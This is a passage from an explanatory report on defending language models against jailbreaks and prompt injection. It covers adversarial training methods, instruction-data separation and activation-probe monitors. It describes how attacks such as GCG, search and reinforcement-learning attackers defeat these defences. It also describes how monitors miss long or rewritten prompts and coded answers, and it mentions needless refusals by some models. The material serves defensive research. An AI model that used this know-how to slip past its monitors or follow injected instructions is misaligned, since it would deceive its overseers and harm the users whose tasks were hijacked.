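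It is hard to tell how many computers such malware has reached. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples of malware that uses AI in some way. Its report, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), says that only 12 had appeared on computers running the company's protection software. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or submissions by researchers. Talos tracks a different kind of malware, but its 84 samples could also include some demonstrations, tests or researchers' submissions.

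### What the records miss

The lack of documented gradient attacks is limited evidence that attackers don't use them. A fully successful evasion attack raises no alarm, and a company that discovers one has little reason to publish it. Even an investigator who has the malicious file often cannot tell whether its author used an algorithm or guessed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out that some real attackers compute gradients, and called for forensic methods that could determine whether any do.

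Their phishing data also had a gap. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this type works. The detector compares a page with the websites of known brands and calculates its confidence that the page imitates one of them. The company blocks the page if the confidence is high, lets it through if it is low, and sends it to an analyst if it is in between. A clumsy disguise tends to produce intermediate confidence. An effective adversarial example would lower the confidence enough for the page to get through without an analyst seeing it. The 9,000 pages therefore show evasions that only partly worked, and may reveal little about the most effective ones.

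Few organisations were looking for such attacks. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, cited a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their machine-learning models. Of 28 companies that Siva Kumar and colleagues surveyed in 2020, only six were ready to assign staff to making models robust. These figures predate the spread of language models, and the situation has probably improved since.

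Practitioners may also have had good reasons for their priorities. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that academic studies often attack a model in isolation, while in practice it is one part of a larger system. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detection in the early 2020s had four layers. The first layers stopped attacks that rely on many queries, and only a few events reached the deep learning in the last layer. The system also didn't respond immediately, so a spammer could not easily tell which change had made a difference.

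### Repair after detection

Blocking the request or the account is the quickest response to an alarm, and the best measured. Against older attacks that did not adapt, rejecting queries reduced the success rate to zero, while banning accounts barely slowed a persistent attacker. Against the 2023 attacks, the rejections themselves helped the attacker. Chen and colleagues suggested waiting before cancelling an account, so that the attacker cannot tell which query caused the alarm. They calculated that the delay could reduce the number of accounts needed by the most effective attack they knew from 97 to 88, which seems a small enough loss to accept for revealing less.

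Retraining takes longer but can remove the underlying weakness. At the phishing company, the pages that analysts confirm as malicious become training examples for the detector. This concentrates the analysts' work on the pages that are hardest for the model to classify, but it doesn't help with evasions that the model accepted with high confidence. Draganovic and colleagues did not measure how much the procedure reduces later evasions. To find out which missed pages deserve attention first, they showed some to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others. They recommend fixing the detector first for pages that both it and users fail to recognise as phishing.

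Frequent updates may also help by changing the detector before an attacker has finished studying it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially difficult when the detector keeps changing. But the repeated retraining of KataGo and of the 2004 spam filter showed that an update does not necessarily remove a weakness. An adversarial example built on the old version may also still fool the new one.

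Learning from live traffic also exposes the model to poisoning, since attackers can send it misleading examples. The phishing company avoids some of this risk because an analyst checks each uncertain page before the detector learns from it. In July 2022, this meant checking about 290 pages a day. With the 10,000 false alarms a day in the example above, a company would have to either check only a sample or let the model learn from unchecked alarms.

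## 2023 to 2026: training language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection

The malware authors who wrote comments for an analyst's AI were attempting a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker controls something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a file, a web page or an email. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Both attacks work through the model's input alone. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) regard both as the same problem that researchers had spent a decade studying in image classifiers. However, the defences that worked on images are harder to apply to text.

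### What changes when the input is text

An attack on an image can follow the gradient in small steps, but an attack on text can't, because a small step from one word usually leads to a position where there is no word. The best-known solution is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from 2023. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for the tokens in a string, runs the model on the shortlisted versions and keeps the best one. According to Nasr and colleagues, a standard run makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a string of 20 tokens. PGD training on CIFAR-10 needed seven attack steps per image.

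Text attacks also have no perturbation budget. An attacker can inject any text into a web page, and perhaps no person will ever read it. Developers therefore cannot train a model on the worst input within a set distance of the original, and testers limit the number of attempts instead.

People are better at attacking text than images, because anyone can try a new made-up scenario on a chatbot but nobody can work out by hand which thousand pixels to brighten. Experts regularly jailbreak language models that automated attacks fail to break.

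It is also harder to tell whether an attack has worked. A language model may refuse at first and then comply, or comply but give a useless answer. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that the length of the answers alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had not used a common length. Their benchmark fixed the length and supplied a classifier to judge the answers. They used its 510 harmful requests to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. At least one attack worked on each model, but none worked on all 33.

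### Training on attack prompts

The same team used the benchmark to test a form of adversarial training called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). The main obstacle was time, because GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 therefore keeps and reuses a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step it draws eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five steps of GCG against the current weights, and then updates the weights. Every 50 steps it replaces a fifth of the pool with new prompts. The 500 training steps used 4,000 attack prompts. Making these from scratch would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, while the whole training run took 128 GPU-hours.

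For an attack prompt x, the method minimises

−log(1 − p(t|x)) − log p(r|x) + L

where t is the compliant answer that GCG tries to produce, r is a fixed refusal, and p is the probability the model gives to each. The first term is 2.3 if the model gives the compliant answer a probability of 0.9, and 0.1 if the probability is 0.1. The second term rewards the refusal. L is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model from refusing everything.

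Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, an open model. GCG then succeeded in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of the same size known for refusing. As with images, the model was mainly protected against the kind of attack used in training. The gain was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. Averaged over all the attacks, the R2D2 model came third, behind two Llama 2 models that had no adversarial training of this kind. It also scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, where a comparable model scored 6.5.

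### Changing activations instead of words

Inside a language model, text becomes lists of numbers, and these can change by small amounts. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Abhay Sheshadri and ten co-authors attacked those numbers directly. They treated the model as two parts, where f turns the text x into activations and g turns the activations into an answer, and looked for the weights θ that solve

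min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

This is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, with the change δ applied inside the network. PGD can again be used to find δ, and a perturbation budget can again limit its size. In the targeted version, the attacker pushes the activations towards a particular harmful answer, and training teaches the model to give a harmless answer y regardless. The paper reported better resistance to jailbreaks than R2D2 with far less computation.

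Every attack prompt has to work through the activations, so this method might protect against prompts that nobody has written yet. But many values of δ don't correspond to any text, so the model may lose some capability by learning to resist attacks that cannot happen. A real prompt can also shift the activations by more than ε.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a method that needs no attacker during training. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its activations with those of the model in training. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, or zero if the similarity is negative. On harmless text, it is the distance between them. The model therefore learns to keep its activations close to the original's during ordinary work and to change them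 when it starts to produce something harmful, so that its answer becomes incoherent. The harmless text included refusals, and leaving them out made the model more robust but less capable.

Circuit Breakers cut the average success rate of attacks on two open models by nearly 90%. Its designers also reported high robustness to an attacker who can change the numbers that represent the input tokens by any amount. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to that attack, and it succeeded every time. The attack requires access to the model's weights.

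### Keeping instructions apart from data

Refusal training does little against prompt injection, because the injected request may be harmless in itself. "Send this file to Fred" is a normal instruction from the user but an attack if it comes from a web page. The model's response therefore has to depend on where the text came from.

StruQ (2024) gives untrusted data its own type of message, separate from those for the user and the developer. The software that assembles the input marks where each message starts and ends, and prevents text in the data from ending its message early. The model then trains on ordinary examples with instructions inserted into their data, and learns to give the answer it should have given without them. This brought the success rate of simple, handwritten injections close to zero.

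Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, kept the separate message type and trained the model on pairs of answers. The good answer y⁺ does what the user asked, and the bad answer y⁻ does what the injection asked. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where x is the input with the injection, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, here 0.1. Suppose the original model gives the good answer a log-probability of −50 and the bad one −20. After some training the values are −30 and −60. The good answer has gained 20 and the bad one has lost 40, so the expression inside σ is 0.1 × 60 = 6, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.002.

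An earlier version of the method always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in practice was often the user's. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated tasks such as email and travel bookings, a model trained this way completed only 15.5% of the tasks and returned an empty answer for some. Chen and colleagues raised this to 84.5% by varying the position of the injection. They also had the original model write both answers, so that training would not teach it another model's style.

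With these changes, the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. On InjecAgent, another benchmark for agents, it fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. GCG, an attack that adapts to the model, still succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1% before training. These figures come from a 2026 revision of the paper. According to that revision, strong adaptive attacks still defeat the method.

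### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and companies, put twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection to a harder test. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against either a fixed list of old attack prompts or a standard attack program with little computing power.

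Their own attacks were four versions of the same cycle of proposing text, scoring the result and changing the best attempts. The first was GCG. The second trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, with five tries per session and 32 sessions per target. The third was a search program in which one language model wrote variations on earlier attempts and another graded them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts. The fourth was a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

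The table gives the highest success rate of any automated attack against each defence. Where the researchers tested a defence with several underlying models, the figure is for the model that did worst.

| Group | Defence | Benchmark | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | AgentDojo | Search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | Search | 100% |
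| Prompting | RPO | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Fixed target phrase | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo | Search | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | AgentDojo | Search | 94% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | AgentDojo | Search | 99% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | AgentDojo | Search | 71% |
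| Filtering | Model Armor | AgentDojo | Search | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | AgentDojo | Search | 95% |

The prompting defences add instructions or markers to the input, and the filters are separate classifiers. The last group relies on a test that is supposedly hidden from the attacker. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about it, and 95% once the attacker knew its design.

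The contestants did even better than the programs. In each of the 29 scenarios that both had attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants a little, because there were many of them and the search had only one run per scenario. The best individual contestant also beat the search, with a 75% success rate, but two others who tried all 29 scenarios did worse than the search.

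In one of the contest's challenges with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. That is a large improvement for an operator who expects a handful of clumsy attempts, but it only delayed hundreds of people who could keep trying.

#### Why the trained defences failed

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign offered no meaningful protection in these tests. Nasr and colleagues compared them with image classifiers trained on weak or ready-made adversarial examples. Training had worked for images only when it optimised the attack against the current model at every step, and none of the three defences did this with strong attacks. The attack that succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers used only text, unlike Schwinn's.

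The three defences helped a little. The search needed a median of 14 queries to first succeed against the original Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against the Meta-SecAlign version. The extra queries might help protect a service that limits how often a user can try. But the attacker in a prompt injection can usually practise elsewhere, particularly when the developer has published the model.

#### What the test assumed

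The researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power to test whether each defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They argued that a defence which fails after a day on a cluster of GPUs is not secure in the way that encryption is. This is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness, but an operator also has to consider whether anyone would spend a day on the attack. In practice, the search rarely needed that much computing power. It usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, and most of its successes came much earlier.

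Nasr and colleagues also warned that their figures should not be used to rank the defences, which faced different attacks on different benchmarks. PIGuard's 71% doesn't make it a better choice than Circuit Breakers, because the two have different purposes. With PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. The underlying model could matter more than the defence. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence succeeded in 75% of the tasks, a lower rate than for most of the defended versions of other models.

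The test left out systems in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside data. Most of its injections could not have worked on such systems, however they were worded. But these designs suit only tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

### Putting strong attacks into training

A year later, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included two of Meta-SecAlign's designers tried what Nasr and colleagues had recommended. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on injections that another language model had refined against Llama's current weights. For each training example, this attacker generated eight injections per round for 30 rounds, using the results of earlier attempts to improve the next ones. Many examples were processed in parallel, and the training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs.

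They also found a flaw in the DPO loss, which compares the model with the original model on the same injected input, where the original tends to follow the injected instructions. In the example above, the loss was almost zero once the good answer had a log-probability of −30 and the bad one −60, so training would nearly have stopped. SecPO instead compares the model with the original model on the clean input. Suppose the original gives the good answer a log-probability of −10 and the bad one −80 on that input. The model in training is then 20 below the original on the good answer and 20 above it on the bad one, so the expression inside σ is −4 and the loss is 4.0. Training continues until the model behaves as if the injection were not there.

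The researchers saved the injections from this run and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows how often three attacks not used in training succeeded against it. The third attack makes only ten attempts per task, but it first trains an attacking model against each defence.

| Attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | With stronger injections | With SecPO loss as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
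| Genetic search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Tree search (TAP), 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (PISmith), 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded on seven of 80 AgentDojo tasks (8.8%), compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The average cost of a successful attack rose from about $6 to $35. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Most of the successful injections presented the attacker's request as a necessary part of the user's task. In about half of the successful attacks on a second agent benchmark, the model also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

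This is the strongest published evidence that adversarial training can protect a language model against adaptive attacks, but the people who designed the defence also ran the tests. The history of an earlier method from the same group is a reason for caution. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, had the model answer an injected input and then scored each token of the answer by

log π₀(token | clean input) − log π(token | injected input)

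SecPO gives tokens that serve the user's task a higher score than tokens that follow the injection, even when both occur in the same answer. DPO scores whole answers, so it cannot make this distinction. In August 2026, PISmith was reported to succeed against the trained Qwen model 9.0% of the time. In October, Chen and colleagues ran the genetic search against a model trained in the same way, and it succeeded 86.7% of the time. Training with the stronger injections reduced that to 34.4%. A low success rate for one adaptive attack therefore does not guarantee a low rate for another, and SecPO has so far been tested against only a few.

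### What developers report

Large developers have their own programmes of attack and retraining. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Chongyang Shi and colleagues at Google, describes Google's programme. The team wrote conversations in which the model uses software tools, had automated attackers insert injections into them, and added answers that ignore the injection and continue the user's task. They kept these answers close to the model's usual style to avoid making it worse at other things. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on these conversations and also used reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers.

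*The Attacker Moves Second* also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. When the model had no defence beyond this training, the search succeeded in all 80 AgentDojo tasks, and half of those successes took no more than 13 queries. Several of Google's researchers worked on both papers.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes success rates for prompt injections in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, shows a sharp improvement over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer, single attempts succeeded 0.43% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6. When it browsed the web without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded in one of 148 test environments, compared with 80% for Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, from the same website. With safeguards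 switched on, they succeeded in none of the 148, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

Attacks succeed more often when attackers can make repeated attempts. On a benchmark of 14 models, a single attempt against Mythos Preview succeeded less than 1% of the time, while attackers given 100 attempts succeeded in about 5% to 6% of cases. The two summaries differ on the exact figures and on whether they apply to the model with or without extended reasoning. Against the worst Gemini model on the same benchmark, attackers given 100 attempts succeeded in 75.6% of cases.

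Newer models have not improved on every test. Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as less robust than Mythos Preview but more robust than Opus 4.8 on coding and computer use, though Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the attack success rate in coding fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Mythos 5, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. If that rate is per attempt, not per scenario, and each attempt has an independent 0.41% chance of success, an attacker would succeed in 56% of scenarios. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports a further improvement in those later models.

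Developers choose the attacks in their own tests, so outside measurements are a useful check. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 1,838 prompt injections in realistic agent tasks, and 20.8% succeeded. They cite a rate of 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the software around the two models differed. They also found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks on another benchmark, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and that needless refusals explained much of the gap.

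According to the same paper, developers keep their large-scale methods for this kind of training private. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell how much a low attack success rate is due to training and how much to filters or other safeguards around the model.

### Model size and reasoning

Larger models are not generally harder to attack. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families and found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks. The differences between families were large, which suggests that training data and methods affect resistance. In the *Meta-SecAlign* tests of prompt injection, GCG succeeded more often against the trained 70-billion-parameter model (47.1%) than against the trained 8-billion-parameter model (20.7%). This may be because more capable models are also better at following instructions they should ignore. After SecPO training,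 the 8-billion and 27-billion models were about equally robust.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers has had inconsistent effects. Single attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 while it was using a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time with extended reasoning and 20.0% without it. The rates for Mythos Preview were nearly the same, at 0.43% with extended reasoning and 0.39% without. In one challenge in the 2025 contest, reasoning cut the success rate of attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash from 28.8% to 10.7%. In another, it nearly doubled the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 5.8% to 11.1%.

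## 2025 to 2026: classifiers and activation probes guarding language models

Training has made language models harder to attack, but attackers who can keep trying still succeed, so developers also put monitors around their models. A monitor can check the text of a conversation, much as a mail filter does, or it can check the model's activations. These approaches were largely separate in the 2010s, when companies filtered mail and queries and researchers studied the activations of image classifiers. Developers later combined them to save money. Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar size makes the service cost about twice as much to run. The model already computes its activations to write an answer, so they add no cost, and a very small classifier can learn to recognise harmful content in them.

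### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic started with classifiers that read text. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system in which two additional language models guard a chatbot. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as it is being written and can stop it at any token.

Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They concentrated on these because a person without expertise would need help with many steps and could not tell right answers from wrong ones, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be much less useful to that person.

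The training data came from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and block. In the chemical weapons example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but prohibit help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for every category. The researchers then had this material translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreak techniques, and another model generated new attacks. Including harmless conversations helped limit false alarms. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data.

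To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten harmful questions. A jailbreak counted as universal if it produced answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nobody found one, and nobody got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than six questions. A software error made one attack appear to succeed by letting up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

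Because the prototype refused too many requests, Sharma and colleagues built a more practical system that refused far fewer. This system refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. The evidence that it resists jailbreaks came from automated tests, not from the 3,000 hours of attacks, which were made on the prototype.

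### Checking the question and the answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in January 2026 two weaknesses that further attacks had revealed in this design. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments and had the model put them together. Others got the model to answer in coded language that a classifier could not interpret without access to the question. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Under two of them, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that damage the answers even less.

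Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It took about 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, so the researchers turned to a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first classifier can wrongly flag harmless exchanges fairly often, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

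Suppose the first classifier in a cascade uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the second uses 3. Checking 1,000 exchanges with the second classifier alone takes 3,000 units. If the first checks all 1,000 and passes on 100, the total is 1,000 + 300 = 1,300 units. Anthropic's first cascade had roughly these proportions. In any cascade, an attack that the first classifier misses never reaches the second. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data.

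### How a probe reads a conversation

The next step was to replace the cheap text classifier with a linear probe. At each token t, the guarded model has a list of activations hₜ. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

pₜ = σ(w·hₜ + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the activations are (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.5, 2) and b is −1.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 1, and the probability is 0.73. A real probe does the same with many thousands of activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion.

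A conversation has many tokens, so the developer needs a rule for combining, or pooling, their scores. Flagging a conversation as soon as one token scores highly would cause many false alarms. Anthropic's probe averages the totals over the latest 16 tokens before applying σ. If one token has a total of 12 by accident and the other 15 have totals of −2, the average is −1.1 and the probability is about 0.25. In use, the service keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

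Training has a complication, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with a perfectly harmless paragraph, and a probe that learned to flag that paragraph would also flag innocent conversations that start the same way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the training loss at each position by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged total at position t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is a constant. With τ at 1 and three positions that score −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the most confident false alarm, which is the one that would have interrupted the user.

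A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges in a set of about 7,000 recorded during earlier attacks, almost matching a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. Averaging their scores gave the best results, and their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. These tests were static, since the attackers had not faced the probe.

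### Forty times cheaper, but how much safer?

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a text classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic recruited people to attack this system and three earlier ones, and asked them to find a single jailbreak that worked on eight harmful questions. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if, for more than five of the eight questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

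| System | Relative cost | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

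The final system now adds only a little computation. It uses over 40 times less than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the original pair of classifiers.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran on real traffic without acting on its results. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that rate would mean about 5,000 refusals a day, some of them perhaps justified. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but most of that improvement came before the probe was added. The exchange classifier and the cascade without a probe both refused slightly fewer requests than the system with the probe.

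The evidence for better security is weaker. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but the difference in the number of high-risk jailbreaks could be due to chance. At the rate measured for the original pair of classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

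According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. Paid volunteers had found none that matched an unguarded model on all the questions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. The comparison used its classifiers for biological weapons and reward programmes that ran from April to September. Developers can therefore now set a harder test than a long search by human volunteers.

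### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell from legitimate security work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes mostly on short prompts, because the activations of a million-token prompt take up an enormous amount of memory. They tested the probes on long prompts made by adding entire code repositories to a harmful request. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

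Averaging a probe's token scores dilutes the signal from harmful tokens in a long prompt. If each harmful token scores 5 and each harmless one −1, a prompt with 40 harmful and 60 harmless tokens averages 1.4, and the probe flags it. A prompt of 100,000 tokens with the same 40 harmful ones averages almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but can flag harmless long prompts, because they have more tokens that might score highly by chance. One such design caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

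The researchers settled on a compromise. Their selected probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, which gives each token a score vⱼ and a weight αⱼ for how relevant it seems. It then calculates a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens,

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

and uses the highest of these averages. Ten such calculations run side by side. A short harmful passage can therefore raise the alarm in a prompt of any length, while a single odd token usually cannot.

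The researchers also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs. It tried about 2,500 designs. The table compares some of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that Google instructed to classify the prompts.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
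|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Highest single score | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
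| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also worked but made training 22 times as expensive. The better probes came close to the language model on most of these measures at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They did worse on conversations that turn malicious only after several messages, where the selected probe missed 26% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

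In Google's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, the probe can make the final decision both to accept and to flag a prompt. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower of two thresholds, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

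The column for rewritten attacks comes from what Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming". Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and another model checked that the rewritten prompt still produced a harmful response. An earlier version let the attacker refine its prompts over several rounds, but this did not work significantly better, so the researchers used single rewrites. The attacker therefore had one try at each prompt and did not respond to being flagged. The selected probe still missed 42.5% of the prompts, and a persistent attacker would probably do better.

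Google has used these findings to deploy probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite *The Attacker Moves Second* for the view that doing so may be impossible. The probes still provide a check that takes little compute for the large majority of misuse, in which the attacker has not studied the monitor.

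### Finding the harmful passage in an agent's work

By the autumn of 2026, language models were finding critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, and cyberattacks had become more common. In November, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI presented a probe for the company's model Beam in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). They cite similar monitors from OpenAI and the interpretability company Goodfire.

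Beam works as an agent, so one session can contain dozens of requests, commands and results. A monitor should flag the session when the user asks for something harmful, stop flagging it if the model refuses, and flag it again if the model later complies. The researchers therefore labelled passages instead of whole conversations. A language model divided each conversation wherever the activity changed, then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each passage. If different lines of reasoning led to different verdicts, the passage stayed unlabelled. This produced over a million labelled passages for training.

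The probe has only about 350,000 parameters. It reads the activations of one layer and keeps a memory of 128 numbers, which it updates at every token, so its score also depends on earlier tokens. In a matched comparison, probes trained on passage labels were much better at locating harmful requests than probes trained on one label per conversation. The former scored about 0.90 and the latter about 0.64 on a version of the AUC that covers only false-positive rates of up to 10%.

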